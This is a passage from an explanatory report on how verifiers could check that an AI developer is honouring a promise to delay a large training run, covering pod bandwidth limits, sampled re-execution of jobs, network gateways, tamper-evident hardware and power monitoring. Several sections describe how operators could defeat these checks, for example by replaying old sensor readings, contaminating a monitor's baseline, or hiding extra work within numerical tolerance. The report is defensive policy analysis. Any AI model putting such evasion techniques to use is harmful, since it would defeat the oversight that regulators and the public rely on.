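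Baker and colleagues expected that states could get around the three technical layers until researchers made substantial progress on them. They also warned that verification could expose secrets, hinder innovation or concentrate power, so they wanted to limit it to work that uses thousands of chips for months.

### Making a large run impossible

A developer can make its chips incapable of a large training run without switching them off. Scher and Thiergart suggested dividing them into pods of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and a very slow connection to everything else. A pod could still run a finished model, because that only requires receiving and sending text. It couldn't usefully join a large training run, because in ordinary training the pods must keep sharing proposed changes to every weight.

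Their example is Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. Each proposed change takes up two bytes, and a training step lasts about 6.2 seconds. Each pod would therefore have to send roughly

(405 × 10^9 × 2) / 6.2 ≈ 131 billion bytes per second.

When running the finished model, the same pod would take in about 40,000 tokens a second. At 17 bits per token, that is 85,000 bytes a second, about 1.5 million times less.

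Newer training methods narrow this gap. Scher and Thiergart assumed that pods could exchange updates a hundredth as often and compress them to a hundredth of their size. Training would then need about 13 million bytes per second. They proposed a limit of 125,000 bytes per second, which is enough for text but would make training about 100 times slower even with these methods.

At that speed, loading the model into a pod would take 75 days, so they suggested a switch that opens a fast connection perhaps once every 48 hours. Pods could also exchange updates during these openings. But each pod would have to train alone for almost 28,000 steps between openings, and in the experiments Scher and Thiergart cited, pods trained alone for 500 steps at most.

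Inspectors could check the cables and switches by eye and leave cameras behind, without seeing any code. They would also need to prevent hidden radio links, perhaps by putting each pod in a metal cage that blocks signals. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart rated the method as highly feasible and thought it could be ready in less than two years.

The limit would interfere with some permitted work. Pods might be unable to produce images or video, and a developer that had delayed only pretraining could no longer do large-scale midtraining or RL on its existing models. Slow connections therefore suit a promise to stop all large training much better than they suit Anthropic's. A company in Anthropic's position could use them for the chips that serve customers and prove in some other way what its other chips were doing.

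### Repeating a sample of the work

A developer can leave its chips unrestricted if a verifier can check what ran on them. The developer records each job in enough detail for someone else to repeat it. The verifier then chooses jobs at random and repeats parts of them in a trusted data centre. If the results match, the developer's account of its compute use is probably accurate.

A fairly small sample is enough to detect false records. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that if 0.1% of records were false, 3,200 random checks would find at least one of them with 96% probability. The formula is the same as for inspecting chips, and again the total number of records doesn't matter.

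Deciding what counts as a match is harder. AI chips round numbers, and differences in hardware or software can change the rounding. *Hawkeye* (2026), a paper about reproducing these effects, explains that small discrepancies can accumulate over a repeated training run until its weights differ from the original's. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) concludes that a mismatch between the hashes of an original model and a retrained one "proves nothing". A verifier can accept results that are close but not identical, but a developer may be able to hide extra work within that tolerance.

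Researchers have made more progress on verifying inference. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) demonstrated that a verifier can reproduce the results of modern inference software down to the last bit if they know certain details of the original set-up. For training, *OVIG* (2026) proposes comparing weight updates while allowing for normal numerical variation. The paper describes exact repetition as difficult to deploy in optimised training, and cryptographic proofs as still too computationally demanding for routine use on large models.

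Verifying inference would help but would not be enough for a six-week delay. The AI Futures Project's proposal describes an example company that uses 25% of its chips to serve customers and run safeguards. If a verifier confirmed all of that work on the illustrative cluster, the other 75% of the chips could still perform about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in six weeks. The verifier could reduce this figure by also checking inference done for the company's research, such as the attempts a model makes during RL.

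### Recording what enters and leaves a data centre

Repeating jobs from the developer's own list doesn't show whether the list is complete. Cankaya and colleagues therefore designed a gateway that would record everything passing between a data centre and the outside world. It would hash each piece of traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier, while the developer kept the originals. The verifier could later pick some hashes and require the developer to produce the matching data in a secure facility, where computers would repeat the work.

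Neither side has to trust the other's processors. A passive splitter in the optical cable lets the developer see exactly what the verifier receives. The gateway also changes features of each message that could carry a hidden signal, such as its timing and certain header numbers. Cankaya and colleagues expected a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

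The gateway is poorly suited to catching the start of a run. It doesn't stop a secret job from running inside the building, but is meant to make it infeasible to get the results out unnoticed. If training data was already inside, the developer might finish the run before anything suspicious crossed the boundary. Taps between the chips could reveal the training itself. Cankaya wrote in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that engineers could add taps to existing data centres at either level. But taps inside the building would have to handle far more data, some of it very sensitive.

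### Hardware that could refuse to start

The methods described so far detect a forbidden run or make it impractically slow. A more ambitious design, FlexHEG, puts a second processor beside each AI chip in a sealed case. Opening the case would trigger a response, such as disabling the chip. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the second processor could count operations, record hashes of the training data, and help prove that certain work did not take place.

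Such hardware could also require cryptographic signatures from several parties before starting a large run. A developer that had promised to wait until January could give one of the signing keys to an auditor, who would withhold the signature until then. This would come closer than any other method to making the promise impossible to break on chips with this hardware.

Nobody has built a prototype of the signature system. Its designers would have to decide who holds the keys and what happens if a signatory doesn't respond. The hardware would also need to detect when a large run is new, since otherwise the developer could describe it as an approved one. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought FlexHEG hardware might take two to five years to develop, although a simpler version added to existing chips could be ready sooner.

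### Trials in 2026

Two companies are building larger tests of these methods. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, from the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes a pilot that combines network taps with repeated computation on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. Amodo is also working on power analysis and on ways to prove that a chip's memory has been wiped. The startup Lucid Computing is running a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded red team tries to defeat the equipment.

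Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* sets targets for the equipment. It should estimate computation from power use with an error of no more than 10%, and detect both unauthorised movement of chips and network traffic above an approved level. Lucid won't see the attackers' plans in advance, and the results will be published even if the equipment fails. On the illustrative cluster, a 10% error could hide about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP over six weeks, which is above the EU's threshold.

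The most detailed results come from trials on single chips. Kimpson's power probe usually caught hidden training within seconds, but it failed when the recordings of permitted work left out idle time. The monitor then raised an alarm during 99.97% of idle time, which made it useless, though a verifier would have noticed the fault immediately.

Other failures were much harder to notice. When Kimpson used idle time to set the alarm level but not to teach the monitor what normal work looked like, the monitor missed all 188 bursts of hidden training and raised no false alarms. A verifier could find this fault by deliberately running some training, because the faulty monitor flagged only 0.17% of it and a working one flagged all of it. But that test might not expose an operator who had slipped training into the recordings, because Kimpson's monitor still caught nearly all ordinary training after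 such sabotage.

Gargiulo and Kulp pointed out that an operator controls the software that reads a chip's own sensors, so the operator could replay old readings from permitted work. An external probe owned by the verifier avoids this, but someone has to install it and probably guard it. Nobody has yet shown that results from one chip carry over to a cluster of 100,000.

Developers have begun to take part in related work. Lawfare reported that Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined had demonstrated a way for all sides to inspect the code used in a check without revealing secrets. Anthropic has also committed to building a prototype that signs a model's outputs to prove which weights produced them, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page about a workshop on AI verification. Such signatures could help verify inference, but they wouldn't show what chips were doing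 when they produced no signed output.

### When development no longer depends on one large run

Many of these designs assume that a dangerous model comes from one very large run on closely connected chips, but developers can already spread training over several sites. Random inspections still work if the directory covers every site, because the run uses the same fraction of all the chips. Spreading the run becomes a problem if several companies cooperate and inspectors visit only one of them.

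Suppose five companies with 100,000 chips each secretly contribute 2,000 chips to a shared run. If inspectors check 22 chips at one company, they have a 36% chance of finding the run. If they check 22 at each company, the chance rises to 89%. Shavit proposed that an international verifier treat all developers as one, which would require governments to cooperate before they knew whether anyone was cheating.

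RL causes different difficulties, because small pods with slow connections between them can generate many of the model's attempts. Scher and Thiergart warned that if this work came to make up most of training, bandwidth limits might barely slow it. Shavit had hoped that developers could commit to their training data before a run began, which would make transcripts harder to fake, but in RL the model produces much of its data during the run.

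Better training methods and growing fleets also reduce the share of a developer's chips needed to reach a given capability. Suppose the compute needed falls to a third each year while the developer's fleet quadruples. If a six-week run used 69% of the chips at first, a six-week run to the same capability would use 5.7% a year later and 0.5% after two years. For a 90% chance of detecting such a run, inspectors would need two inspections at first, 39 after one year and about 480 after two.

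A national agency could manage even 480 inspections. Recognising the run would be harder, because at 0.5% of the fleet it would look like an ordinary experiment, and inspectors would need to know much more about each job. Shavit argued that the runs of most concern would probably still be those near the frontier, which would remain large. Size also helps inspectors check a promise about a company's next frontier model, since a competitive successor will probably use a large share of the company's chips.

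### What these methods could do for a promise to wait

The methods differ in how quickly they could reveal that a developer had started a training run it promised to delay, and in how much information they would expose.

| Method | When it could raise an alarm | What the verifier would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting chips for snapshots | Within days, if inspections are frequent | Hashes, and whether the transcript passed; the trusted cluster would handle the data and weights |
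| Slow connections between pods | When someone changes a cable or switch | The layout of the data centre, but no code |
| Repeating a sample of jobs | After the next round of checks | Whether the records were accurate, if the trusted data centre is secure |
| Taps at the edge of the data centre | Possibly not until results leave | Hashes and the amount of traffic |
| Power sensors | Within seconds in small trials | The type of work, but not which model |
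| Required signatures | Before the run starts | When the developer wants to begin a large run |

A power sensor is the fastest method, but it would also flag the RL and midtraining that Anthropic's promise permits. Sampling snapshots or jobs is slower but could show which model the chips were training. A verifier could use power readings to decide which jobs to examine first.

How much a developer reveals depends heavily on the trusted data centre. In principle, the verifier could receive only a yes or no. But this requires a facility that can handle a leading company's code, data and weights without leaking them, and Scher and Thiergart called building one "a tall order". Until such facilities exist, a developer that wants its work checked has to show people more than it would like.

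None of this hardware will be ready in time to check a delay that ends in January 2027. But Scher and Thiergart emphasised that greater access can often replace missing technology, and random sampling doesn't need special chips. An evaluator already working inside a company could pick chips at random each week and ask to see the code and weights on each one. Three picks would usually be enough to find a run that was using most of the chips. A company could still cheat by faking what it showed the evaluator, but it would need to have a convincing fake ready for any chip the evaluator might pick.
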